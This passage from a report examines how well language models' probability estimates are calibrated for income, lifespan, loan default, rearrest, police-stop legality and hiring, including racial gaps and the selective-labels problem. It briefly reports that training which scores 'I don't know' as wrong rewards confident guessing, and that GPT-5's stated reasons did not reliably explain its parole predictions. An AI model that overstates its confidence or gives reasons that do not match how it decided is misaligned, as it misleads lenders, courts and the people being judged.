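| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The logistic regression had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUC of 0.79, and XGBoost had 0.00 and 0.90.

With the multiple-choice prompt, GPT-4o mini ranked people better than the logistic regression, but its probabilities were off by 24 percentage points on average. Its Brier score was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 from giving every person the base rate of 37%. Asking for a written number cut the Brier score to 0.16 but lowered the AUC a little, probably because the models wrote only a few different numbers and so gave many people the same score.

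The written-number prompt helped most instruction-tuned models, but Llama 3 70B barely improved. On other census questions, the order of the models changed. For predicting whether a person had a job, GPT-4o mini's written numbers had an ECE of 0.23 and Llama's had 0.05. For predicting whether a young adult had moved house in the past year, the ECEs were 0.22 and 0.05. But neither model ranked people much better than chance on that question (their AUCs were 0.49 and 0.52), so Llama's predictions there were little more useful than giving everyone the base rate, despite their low ECE.

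Each of the five census tasks had at least one well-calibrated model, but the model differed between tasks. A bank therefore can't assume that a model calibrated for income will also be calibrated for loan defaults. Cruz and colleagues conclude that users will probably always need some recorded outcomes to check a model against. This weakens the main attraction of using a language model for risk scores, which is that it needs no past cases. The way users ask for a probability also needs checking. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that broad comparisons have found large effects from the prompt and no method that is best everywhere.

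### What instruction tuning does to the probabilities

Sixteen of the 17 models formed eight pairs, each with a base version (the raw text predictor) and an instruction-tuned version. With the multiple-choice prompt, tuning raised the ECE on the income task in six of the eight pairs. Base models were underconfident and gave most people scores close to 0.5, while tuned models were overconfident and often gave scores close to 0 or 1.

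Tuning did not make Llama 3 70B any better at telling high earners from low earners, since its AUC was 0.86 both before and after. But tuning changed the model from underconfident by 7 percentage points to overconfident by 22.

Cruz and colleagues also varied how much information the models received about each person. They began with only race and place of birth, which are weak predictors of income, and added two facts at a time. Both versions of Mixtral 8x7B were less confident when given fewer facts, as they should be. But the tuned version's scores remained much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.41, depending on the number of facts, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

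Studies using questions with an answer key have found the same damage. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that tuning worsened calibration in every language tested, including those unlikely to appear in the tuning data. According to *BaseCal* (2026), the overconfidence comes from both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on human feedback, a later stage that rewards answers people prefer.

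*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for overconfidence in language models. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward confident guessing. The paper also reports that tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. If this applies to judgements about people, a recruiter who asks a model to rate a CV and then asks how sure it is will get a higher figure than one who presents the same rating as a colleague's.

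The effect of tuning on written probabilities is less clear. Cruz and colleagues found that tuning generally improved them across five tasks, although on the income task it helped four model pairs and hurt the other four. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that tuned models were worse calibrated than base models even when the prompt asked for their confidence. The two findings may be compatible, since a model's confidence in its own answer is different from its estimate of the share of similar people who earn over $50,000. The census result from Cruz and colleagues seems more relevant to risk scores.

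### Gaps between racial groups

Cruz and colleagues compared calibration for Asian, Black and White people, the three largest racial groups in the data. The worst model, the tuned Mixtral 8x22B, scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. The gap was 0.13 for the tuned Yi 34B. With a gap of 0.17, a Black applicant and an Asian applicant who both have a 60% chance of a high income might get scores of 0.45 and 0.62. A lender that required at least 0.5 would turn down only the Black applicant.

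Most models showed no such gap, but smaller differences in the same direction were common among the tuned models. Some base models instead overestimated Black people's incomes. Asking GPT-4o mini for a written number reduced both the differences between groups and the overall error.

The models hardly used race itself. When the researchers shuffled one fact at a time among the people in the data, shuffling race reduced the AUC least. Deleting race from the prompt would therefore probably not close the gap.

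Overconfidence can also create a difference between groups by itself. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to everyone with a 70% chance of a high income, and 0.1 to everyone with a 30% chance. It treats people with the same chance identically. But if 70% of one group and 30% of another have the higher chance, the average errors differ:

| | Group with more high earners | Group with fewer high earners |
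|---|---|---|
| Average true chance | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Average score | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Error | 0.08 too high | 0.08 too low |

Cruz and colleagues think this partly explains why the tuned models' average errors disadvantaged Black people, while the base models' errors favoured them. It can't explain the gap of 0.17, because that gap is between people with the same true chance. Other facts that differ between racial groups, such as occupation or place of birth, may explain that gap.

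A low score can hurt or help the person being scored, depending on what the model predicts. Underestimating income may lead a lender to refuse an applicant, while underestimating the risk of rearrest may lead a court to release a defendant. The income result therefore shows that language models can be miscalibrated by race, but not which group would be disadvantaged in court. It also concerns present income, whereas lenders and courts have to predict future behaviour.

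### Predicting how long people will live

The census gives one outcome per person, so the income test can only compare averages over many people. Michael and colleagues avoided this limit with LifeEval, which tests guesses about age at death. Its 808 questions are about types of people, such as American men who have lived to at least 25, and each allows a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

The right probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess of k years with a margin of r years, it is

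P(within r years of k) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r.

Here Sᵢ is the chance that a person of the given sex who has reached the minimum age will also reach age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. If 10 of 100 such people die at 79, 80 or 81, a guess of 80 has a 10% chance of being within one year.

The five reasoning models in the study had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The reasoning models' guesses would come true 54% of the time, and their average stated confidence was also 54%. The chat models' guesses would come true 53% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 67%. The reasoning models' advantage therefore came almost entirely from more accurate confidence rather than better guesses.

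Some of that advantage may come from memorization, because the life tables are public. Claude Sonnet 4, which was itself one of the models in the study, checked the answers for clear use of actual table values. It found this in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3, but in fewer than 1% of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the answers with no sign of memorization, the two Claude models had ECEs of 0.037 and 0.071. The chat models averaged 0.133, though the best of them, GPT-4o, scored 0.084. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, but the lead over the best chat model was small.

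#### The hard-easy effect

The models' stated confidence rose as the questions became easier, but by less than their true chance of being right. When the allowed error widened from one year to 20 years, the true chance rose from 9.6% to 92.0%, while stated confidence rose only from 34.2% to 80.5%. Psychologists found this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

On the study's questions with answer keys, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on logic problems from the American law school admission test and was right 36% of the time. On science trivia, it stated 92% confidence and was right 97% of the time. This difference is a reason to distrust averages such as the 88% confidence and 79% accuracy that Michael and colleagues report for all their questions, because an easier mix of questions would have made the same models look less overconfident.

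The usual explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so a model that can't fully tell hard questions from easy ones stays near its usual confidence on both, which is too high for the hard questions and too low for the easy ones.

Even a calibrated forecaster can show this effect. Suppose half of the answers in a test are right, and a forecaster gives 50% confidence for every one. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over the whole test, but overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. So the effect alone doesn't prove that a model's probabilities are wrong. The chat models were also overconfident by 14 points on average, which is stronger evidence against them because random noise around the correct confidence level would not produce that gap.

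The effect could matter for fairness where some groups are harder to predict than others. If a lender has little information about recent immigrants, a model that doesn't lower its confidence enough will be most overconfident about them. LifeEval can't test this, because its questions contain only a person's sex and minimum age. Michael and colleagues don't report calibration separately for men and women.

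### Companies with a known risk of default

Dai and colleagues released ProbabilityBench, a set of simulated cases, in October 2026. It has three worlds: credit risk, peer review of scientific papers, and an audit for AI systems that leak secrets.

In the credit world, a program draws a company's industry, the state of the economy and eight facts about the company's finances. It also draws a random adjustment that no memo ever mentions. The company defaults if

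cash generation + cash buffer + refinancing + adjustment < debt service + principal due.

The program then writes a memo that describes some of these facts and leaves out others. The memo also includes eight details, such as the number of employees, that a model has to identify as irrelevant.

The healthcare company with a default risk of 0.123 shows how this works. Its strong cash flow adds 7 units. The contraction and the company's dependence on three customers subtract 2.5, and its flexible operations restore 1. Refinancing adds nothing and debt service subtracts 2, so 3.5 units remain. The memo leaves out the cash buffer and the principal due, but the researchers know how likely each possible value of them is. For each combination of values, the table gives the chance of default, which depends on the random adjustment.

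| | Principal due 1 (48% likely) | Principal due 3 (27%) | Principal due 6 (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash buffer 1 (45% likely) | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Cash buffer 3 (27%) | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Cash buffer 5 (28%) | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Weighting each cell by its likelihood gives a 12.3% probability of default. Almost all of that comes from companies with a small cash buffer and a large repayment due, which nearly always default. Most other companies with the same memo are safe. A lender could usually tell the two groups apart by asking about the buffer and the repayment.

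#### Scoring each probability

Because the true probability p is known for every memo, Dai and colleagues can score each answer q separately. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a yes/no outcome is

KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The score is zero when the answer, q, equals the correct probability, p, and grows with the gap between them. False certainty is penalized especially heavily. For the healthcare company, an answer of 20% is about 8 points too high and scores 0.02. An answer of 5% is about 7 points too low and scores 0.04, while an answer of 1% scores 0.20. The benchmark averages these scores over all the memos.

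KL divergence also penalises a model that gives everyone the base rate, but ECE doesn't. In the version of the credit world that the researchers used to compare models, 21.1% of companies default, and a model that gave every company that probability would have a KL divergence of about 0.30.

Dai and colleagues compared eight language models and eight decision models. Each model saw 25 memos with their outcomes and then judged 900 new ones in three batches. These memos left out the cash buffer but included the principal due. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest average KL divergence in the credit world, and Perplexity Decider, a decision model, was the cheapest. Across the three worlds, most of the models that gave the best quality for their price were decision models. The best model again depended on the task, with GPT-5.6 Terra doing best in the peer-review world.

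Putting past cases in the prompt, as a lender might, does not always improve a model's probabilities. The researchers tested this with up to 50 examples on the decision model Jev and on GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model. The examples helped both models in the credit world. In the peer-review world, however, Luna's KL divergence rose from 0.199 without examples to 0.411 with 50, which is worse than the score of about 0.36 it would have got by giving every paper the base rate.

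#### Why a perfect score can fail an audit

Dai and colleagues also tested a common way of auditing scores. They treated the true probabilities as a model's scores and checked them against sampled outcomes in dozens of groups, such as companies in one industry during a contraction. Although the true probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the audit showed an error at every sample size they tried.

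In a limited sample, some groups' default rates will differ from the predicted rates by chance, and an audit that reports the largest error it finds tends to pick out those groups. In a group of 100 companies that each have a 20% risk of default, the actual default rate will typically miss 20% by about 4 percentage points. An auditor who checks a lender's scores for dozens of groups should therefore expect some to look miscalibrated even if the scores are perfect. In small groups, the same noise can also hide real errors.

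ProbabilityBench gives the most precise measurements of the three benchmarks, but its cases are the least like real ones. The memos contain judgements such as "strong cash flow", which a loan officer would normally work out from accounts. The default rule is also invented, so a model that knew a lot about real companies could still score badly. The credit cases are about companies, so they can't show whether a model treats people of different races or sexes differently.

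### Results for newer models

The models in the census and lifespan tests are now old, and newer ones solve far harder problems. Results from 2026 suggest that the calibration of newer models has not improved as reliably as their ability to solve problems.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents and ran each question three times. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98%, but only 83% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on its most confident answers, where its stated confidence averaged 94.5% and 94.8% of the answers were right.

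Sánchez's published figures imply an expected calibration error of about 0.16 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.05 for Fable 5. The errors rose to about 0.19 and 0.10 when the folder also held irrelevant documents. Part of the error may come from the grading, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers that were formatted differently, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". The answers were in the documents, so the test measured how well the models' stated confidence matched whether they had found the right answer, not how well they predicted defaults.

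*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger error. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give its chance for each. On the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, it gave an average chance of 61.7% but settled only nine (10.3%), for an ECE of 0.513. Its probabilities still partly separated the conjectures it settled from those it didn't, with an AUC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70.

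The way the researchers chose the conjectures probably exaggerates the error. A list of problems with an estimated chance of at least 50% will include many that the model overestimated and leave out those it underestimated. A lender that approves everyone above a cut-off faces the same difficulty. If its scores contain random errors, scores that are too high will be more common among approved applicants than among all applicants. Approved borrowers will then default more often than their scores predict, even if the errors cancel out across all applicants.

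Language models did much better in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), where they estimated how often AI agents would succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks. Their calibration errors were 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. The prompt described the agents and gave the benchmark results of every agent except the one being estimated. The models were also estimating an overall success rate, which is easier to predict than the outcome of a single case. A lender can give a model similar information if it has comparable past cases, but Luna's results on peer review are a reason to test whether this helps.

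### What the benchmarks don't measure

Renda and colleagues write that language models' ability to reason under uncertainty remains "poorly characterized", because most tests use questions with well-defined answers. Fairness has been tested least. Of the tests described here, only folktexts reports calibration by race, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. The tests of 2026 models cover documents, mathematics, software agents and simulated cases, so they can't show whether the racial gaps in the census results have shrunk, grown or changed direction.

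Outsiders also struggle to find out what causes a commercial model's errors. OpenAI offers no base version of GPT-4o mini, so Cruz and colleagues could not measure how instruction tuning had changed it. When a company changes its training, users can measure the new model's calibration, but they usually can't tell which stage of training affected it.

The benchmarks also have complete outcome data, which lenders and employers lack. The census records the incomes of everyone in the test, and ProbabilityBench includes the risk of every company. A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it approves them, and an employer sees the work only of the people it hires. Calibration among those people may be weak evidence of calibration among rejected applicants.

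## Tests on court, credit and hiring cases

Nobody knows the right probability for a real defendant, borrower or job applicant. Researchers who test models on real cases therefore compare the models' answers with what later happened to many people, or with what an expert decided. They can measure accuracy (how often a yes or no is right), ranking ability or calibration, but few studies in these three sectors measure calibration.

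### Predicting rearrest

Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to assess each person's risk of rearrest. They compared the results with those of a machine-learning model fitted to 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than the fitted model, although nobody had trained it for that task. The abstract mentions no test of calibration, so the result is evidence that GPT-5 can tell riskier people from safer ones, but not that its risk estimates are calibrated.

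A sample of 113 is also small. If 30 of these people had been rearrested, an AUC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.12. Calibration would be even harder to measure, because sorting 113 people into ten bins leaves about 11 in each. In a bin with a true risk of 30%, the observed rate would typically differ from that by 14 percentage points by chance alone.

GPT-5's advantage may come from the transcripts. Laqueur and Copus point out that statistical scores generally need structured data and can't use rare details of a case, while a language model can read about them. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) fits this explanation. Its language model predicted which defendants would reoffend, but the records were already in table form, so the model could add only general knowledge. Its predictions explained nothing more once the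 researchers had accounted for the facts in the table. This is weak evidence because none of the recorded facts, including a defendant's prior history, predicted reoffending well either.

Laqueur and Copus also found that GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions. If it predicted a high risk for a prisoner and mentioned a poor disciplinary record, a parole board couldn't assume that the record had raised the estimate. A prisoner who responded to that point might be addressing something that had not affected the prediction.

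Older models did less well. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo on 1,000 defendants from the COMPAS data. The prompt gave each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Earlier researchers had asked untrained people the same question online. The models were no more accurate than those people, and on average were less accurate than COMPAS by under two percentage points.

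All three models answered "yes" more often than the base rate of 47.6%, and the excess was largest for Hispanic defendants. The untrained people and COMPAS stayed close to the base rate. This looks like miscalibration, but yes/no answers can't establish it, because "yes" is the best answer for anyone whose risk is above 50%. Settling the question would have required the models' probabilities, which not every company's interface supplied.

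The answers also depended on things that should not matter. Adding a photo made the models more accurate, but Mallari and colleagues think the mere presence of an image changed the predictions. An instruction to ignore protected traits and treat discrimination as illegal could make the number of "yes" answers collapse. Adding COMPAS scores or other people's predictions to the prompt helped more, and the models then sometimes did better than the untrained people.

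#### Agreement with experts

Some studies compare models with professionals rather than with actual outcomes. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, Farber (2025) invented ten cases for the HCR-20, a guide that clinicians use to judge the risk of violence from 20 factors. Three criminologists and three language models (Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini) rated each case from 1 to 5. The models had general instructions but not the guide's manual.

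The models' average rating was 3.4 and the experts' was 2.8. The top two levels made up 47% of the models' ratings, compared with 30% of the experts'. In one case, a criminologist noted that the patient's impulse control had improved over the past six months, while Claude treated his history of violence as a sign that he would be violent again. The models also recommended intensive treatment more often than the experts did, and gradual return to the community less often.

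These differences could matter for fairness, since a model that gives more weight to a person's record also gives more weight to any unequal policing that contributed to it. But the people in the cases are fictional, so there are no outcomes to check whether the models were too harsh or the experts too lenient. The models agreed with each other more than the experts did (0.79 against 0.56, where 1 is full agreement), but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, so their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy.

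*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) has the same limit. It compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases. A model that copied every human decision would get a perfect score, even on the cases the humans got wrong.

#### When the outcome is rare

Serious violence is much rarer than rearrest, so a "high risk" label for it is less reliable. *The Contextual Imperative*, a proposal for judging language models in forensic work, calculates that at a base rate of 5%, fewer than 30% of the people flagged by even a high-performing model will have the predicted outcome.

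Suppose 50 of 1,000 people will be violent. A model flags 40 of those 50 (80%) and 95 of the other 950 (10%), so only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. A judge who sees only the flag could easily assume a much higher risk. If the judge saw calibrated probabilities instead, the probabilities for those 135 people would average about 30%.

### Judging whether a police stop was legal

The best evidence of calibration from a legal task concerns whether police officers gave legally sufficient reasons for past stops. Under American law, officers may stop someone only if they can point to specific facts that make them suspect a crime. *Prose and Cons*, by Abrams and Choi, used 41,332 stops from a large American city, each with the officer's written explanation. Attorneys for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the city had read each explanation and recorded whether it met the legal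 standard.

Abrams and Choi fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on most of these examples, then tested it on stops it had not seen. They also gave detailed legal instructions to GPT-5.2, a newer model, without fine-tuning it, and trained a law student to do the same task.

| | Accuracy | Ranking ability (AUC) | Largest share of stops it could judge with 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 90.1% | 0.94 | 85% |
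| Llama 3.2 8B, fine-tuned | 87.9% | 0.90 | 75% |
| Logistic regression | 83.4% | 0.82 | 51% |
| GPT-5.2, instructions only | 81.5% | 0.78 | 17% |
| Law student | 77.0% | 0.76 | 42% |

The accuracy figures overstate performance because the attorneys found 80.3% of the stops legal. Answering "legal" every time would have been more accurate than the law student and about as accurate as GPT-5.2. The AUC and the last column separate the models better.

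For the last column, the researchers ranked the stops by each model's confidence and kept adding less certain ones until accuracy fell to 95%. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 could judge 85% of stops with 95% accuracy. Its overall accuracy was 90.1%, which implies that it judged only 62% of the remaining stops correctly.

Abrams and Choi call a model well calibrated when its accuracy falls steadily as they add less certain cases. This tests whether confidence ranks the cases correctly, so a model that overstated its confidence everywhere could still pass. They also compared accuracy directly with the predicted probability. The fine-tuned models again followed the expected pattern, with high accuracy for probabilities near 0 and 1 and lower accuracy near 0.5.

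GPT-5.2 failed both tests. It was less accurate on its most confident answers than across the most confident half of its answers, so it was overconfident at the extremes. Abrams and Choi think this is because GPT-5.2 never received feedback on its mistakes, whereas the fine-tuned models learned from tens of thousands of examples.

#### Why this is easier than predicting behaviour

The officer's explanation contains everything needed to judge a stop, so a good enough reader could answer almost every time. Even the best reader of a defendant's file could not predict rearrest that reliably, because some of the uncertainty is irreducible. The fine-tuned model's success is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning on arrest records would produce equally confident and accurate predictions.

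In the legal task, an attorney for the city also reviewed 1,311 of the stops and agreed with the plaintiffs' attorneys on 87.0% of them. Agreement was 65.4% in the eighth of stops where the fine-tuned model was least confident, and 95.6% in the eighth where it was most confident. Much of the model's uncertainty therefore seems to reflect real legal ambiguity.

The model's 90.1% accuracy measures how often it matched the judgements of the plaintiffs' attorneys, who also supplied its training labels. That is higher than the attorneys' 87.0% agreement, but it doesn't mean the model is better than a lawyer. The city's attorney represented the other side, and if that attorney had supplied the labels, the model might have learned a more lenient standard and looked just as accurate.

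#### What the probabilities showed about race

Abrams and Choi then used the model to estimate the chance that each of about a million stops was legal. They kept these probabilities instead of converting them to yes or no, so that a stop at 55% counted differently from one at 95%. Among stops by the same officer in similar circumstances, stops of Black suspects were 1.0 percentage point more likely to be illegal than stops of White suspects.

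A model that erred slightly more often in one direction on stops of Black suspects could produce such a gap by itself. The researchers checked for this using stops left out of the model's training data, and found only small, statistically insignificant differences in error between groups. But the check used only about 4,000 stops. By a rough calculation, its margin of error for the difference between Black and White suspects would be nearly two percentage points, so it could miss a bias as large as the gap.

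### Predicting loan defaults

A lender's system can include a language model that has no part in estimating risk. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system and tested it on public data from 32,581 loan applications, of which 21.8% ended in default. Four decision-tree models and a neural network each estimated the chance of default, and another small network combined their estimates. The language model, Microsoft's phi-2, then wrote an explanation of the result for the loan officer.

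The combined score ranked applicants very well, with an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.940 for the best single model. In practice the difference was small. At the researchers' cut-offs, the combined score identified six more of the 1,422 defaults in the test set and declined four fewer good applicants.

The probabilities were much worse than the ranking. In a sample of 500 applications, the calibration error was 0.117, more than twice the limit of 0.05 that Pratama and Tseng had set. They blame the tendency of neural networks to be miscalibrated and a training method that improves the ranking of rare defaults by distorting the probabilities. A standard correction was available, but they didn't apply it.

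The error affects the loan officer because the system uses the same probability to label each applicant as high, moderate or low risk. If "moderate" began at 20%, an applicant with a true risk of 12% and a score of 24% would get the wrong label, and the officer would have no way to notice. The score was also unstable. Changing the inputs by about 1% moved it by 7.8 percentage points on average and by 33 in the worst case.

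The system passed the study's check for disparity between groups, with a gap of 0.064 against a limit of 0.10. A lender that reported only this check and the AUC would make the system look fair and accurate, even though its probabilities were wrong.

#### What the language model added

The language model, Phi-2, introduced a separate error. One applicant, aged 34 with an income of $92,000, asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system put the chance of default at 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan. Phi-2 left out the loan's size and wrote that the applicant's age, income and venture plans raised the risk, although the system's analysis showed that all three had lowered it.

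Pratama and Tseng think the model relied on general beliefs about credit, such as the idea that venture loans are risky, instead of the figures in its prompt. They stress that one case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that telling a model to stick to the supplied facts isn't enough. They recommend checking each explanation against those facts before anyone reads it. An applicant who received this explanation might try to raise their income, when asking for a smaller loan would have helped more.

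Language models can also distort a probability when they put it into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions from another system, each with a likelihood and a degree of uncertainty, and had them choose a suitable verbal description. They conclude that current models aren't reliable enough to do this on their own. A model's wording could therefore mislead a loan officer even if the lender's original estimate, such as 12%, was calibrated.

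#### A language model's own estimate of default

Other researchers ask the language model itself for the probability. Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, did this for loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform, without giving the model any past cases. They describe the probabilities that models give when asked directly as noisy, and argue that models are better at comparing two cases. Their method, PRISM, builds a probability from such comparisons:

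1. Pick one fact about the borrower, such as a previous default, and a random selection of the other facts.
2. Show the model two versions of the borrower, one with the chosen fact and one without it, and ask for the probability of default in each.
3. Convert both probabilities p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and take the difference.
4. Repeat with other random selections and average the differences, which gives the fact's contribution.
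5. Add the contributions of all the facts to a starting value, and convert the total back to a probability.

For loans and other data in tables, Nan and colleagues fill in missing facts with those of a typical borrower, because a model may treat "unknown" as a bad sign. They report that their method predicted loan, income, stroke and heart disease outcomes better than asking the model directly.

The comparisons determine how borrowers differ in risk, but the overall level of risk depends on the starting value. Nan and colleagues suggest using the average rate in the population or, if that is unknown, log-odds of zero, which is a 50% risk. Suppose a borrower's facts add 0.5 to the log-odds. The borrower's risk of default is then 29% if the starting value is 20%, and 62% if it is 50%. Both starting values put borrowers in the same order, so a test of ranking would not detect the difference.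 A lender with no records can't get a calibrated level of risk from the comparisons alone.

Results for one kind of loan may not carry over to another. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested language models on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets without giving them past cases, and their performance varied widely. The study therefore looked for ways to predict, without recorded outcomes, which tasks a model would do well on.

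A model may also have already seen the answers in a public dataset. The LendingClub and COMPAS records have been public for years and may be in models' training data. Dai and colleagues showed how much this could inflate a result by giving an AI agent the outcomes of the simulated cases before testing it on them. The agent could then reach 100% accuracy, which is higher than the memos alone would allow. The same predictions were worse than the best possible ones when the researchers scored them against the true probabilities.

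### Scoring job applicants

Hiring studies have an extra difficulty because the outcome is often another person's opinion of the applicant. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) tested language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and compared the models with its own product, Match Score. They counted candidates as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, a job offer or a hire.

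Eightfold's Match Score had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for the language models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek R1. The comparison favoured Match Score because Eightfold had trained it on earlier hiring data, whereas the language models got only the CV and the job description. If recruiters could see Match Scores while they chose whom to interview, some of the agreement between the scores and their choices would also come from the scores' influence on recruiters.

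#### Why fitting the job description is a weaker test

The prompt was to judge how relevant a CV was to a job description, based on skills, experience and education. Even a perfect judgement of relevance might be a poor guide to how well the person would do the job, because the CV may leave out what matters most and the job description may include requirements that the work doesn't need.

Using interviews and hires as the outcome doesn't solve this. Suppose recruiters prefer applicants from well-known companies, but those applicants do no better at the job than anyone else. A model with the same preference would predict who gets interviewed but not who performs well. A high AUC in such a study shows that the model agrees with recruiters, including any who discriminate.

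The scores also can't be calibrated in the form the prompt requested, because a relevance score of 7 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any event that happens 70% of the time. An employer could convert the scores into probabilities by recording how many people with each score later did well, but would need outcomes for many of them. Anzenberg and colleagues instead split each model's scores at the median and counted the upper half as selected.

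#### Differences between racial groups

They then divided the lowest selection rate among racial groups by the highest. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. GPT-4o selected 59.3% of Native American candidates and 76.6% of Asian candidates, a ratio of 0.774. The language models' ratios ranged from 0.640 for o3-mini to 0.809 for DeepSeek R1, while Match Score's was 0.957. When the researchers grouped candidates by both race and sex, every language model's ratio was below 0.8.

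The gaps appeared even though the researchers had removed names, locations and other personal details from the CVs and told the models not to consider race. Something else in the CVs must therefore differ between the groups, which could be relevant experience or something that only looks relevant.

Selection rates can't show whether the experience predicts performance. If it does, a fair score would also select the groups at different rates, and if it doesn't, the models are unfairly rejecting capable people. Match Score's near-equal rates don't answer the question either. An employer would need to know how candidates with the same score in each group performed at work, and it can learn that only for the people it hires.

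### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Courts, lenders and employers see outcomes only for the people they release, lend to or hire, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. GPT-5's result on parole therefore can't include anyone who was never released from prison.

The people missing from the data matter because judges and loan officers don't choose at random whom to release or approve. Suppose a model gives 1,000 applicants from group A a 30% risk of default and is perfectly calibrated for them, so 300 would default if they all got loans. A loan officer checks their bank statements, which the model wasn't given, and finds that 500 have steady accounts and 500 don't. Those with steady accounts have a 10% risk of default, and the others have a 50% risk. The officer approves only the 500 with steady accounts, and 50 of them default.

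When a model predicts a 30% risk of default and the recorded default rate is 10%, an auditor will conclude that the model overstates the risk by 20 percentage points. If the lender then lowers the predicted risk to 10% and approves people automatically, 30% of them will default.

Suppose another 1,000 applicants, from group B, have the same score and the same true risk, but their bank statements contain nothing that helps the officer decide. The officer approves 500 of them at random.

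| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 30% | 30% |
| True risk among all applicants | 30% | 30% |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 10% | 30% |
| Apparent error in the score | 20 points too high | None |

The model treats the two groups identically and predicts both accurately, but the audit makes it look unfair to group A. Lowering group A's scores to fix this would give its future applicants an undeserved advantage over group B. The distortion can also hide a real bias. If group B's true risk were only 10%, the model would overstate it by 20 points, but the audit would show no difference because the default rate among approved applicants would be 10% in both groups.

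This distortion arises when the decision uses information that the model didn't have. If the lender approved everyone below a certain risk score and nobody else, the outcomes at each approved score would come from a representative sample of the people with that score. But the lender would still have no outcomes for people with higher scores, who were refused loans.

More records of the same kind don't help, because they don't show whether refused applicants would have defaulted. In group A, 50 of the 500 approved applicants defaulted. Anywhere from none to all of the 500 refused applicants might have defaulted if approved, so the true rate among all 1,000 could be anything from 5% to 55%.

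A lender could narrow that range by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it lent to 100 of them and 50 defaulted, it could estimate the default risk at 50% for the refused group and 30% for the whole group. The lender would lose money on those 50 loans, and the borrowers would face the consequences of default. An employer could similarly hire a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject.

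A court can hardly release defendants at random when it believes they are dangerous. But where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can compare strict judges with lenient ones, who release some people the strict judges would have detained. The outcomes of those people give some information about the risk posed by detained defendants, but not about the risk posed by defendants whom every judge would detain.

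The problem doesn't affect every use of a model. Abrams and Choi don't see the stops that officers chose not to make, so they can't say how often the police let someone go whom they could legally have stopped. But they aim to check the stops that officers made, and the attorneys can judge any explanation they are given for those.

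## Tests that change only the identity or repeat the same file

An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job, but some tests of its hiring model don't use job outcomes, so the missing data can't distort their results. The employer can submit the same CV twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and compare the scores. It can also resubmit the CV unchanged and check whether the score stays the same.

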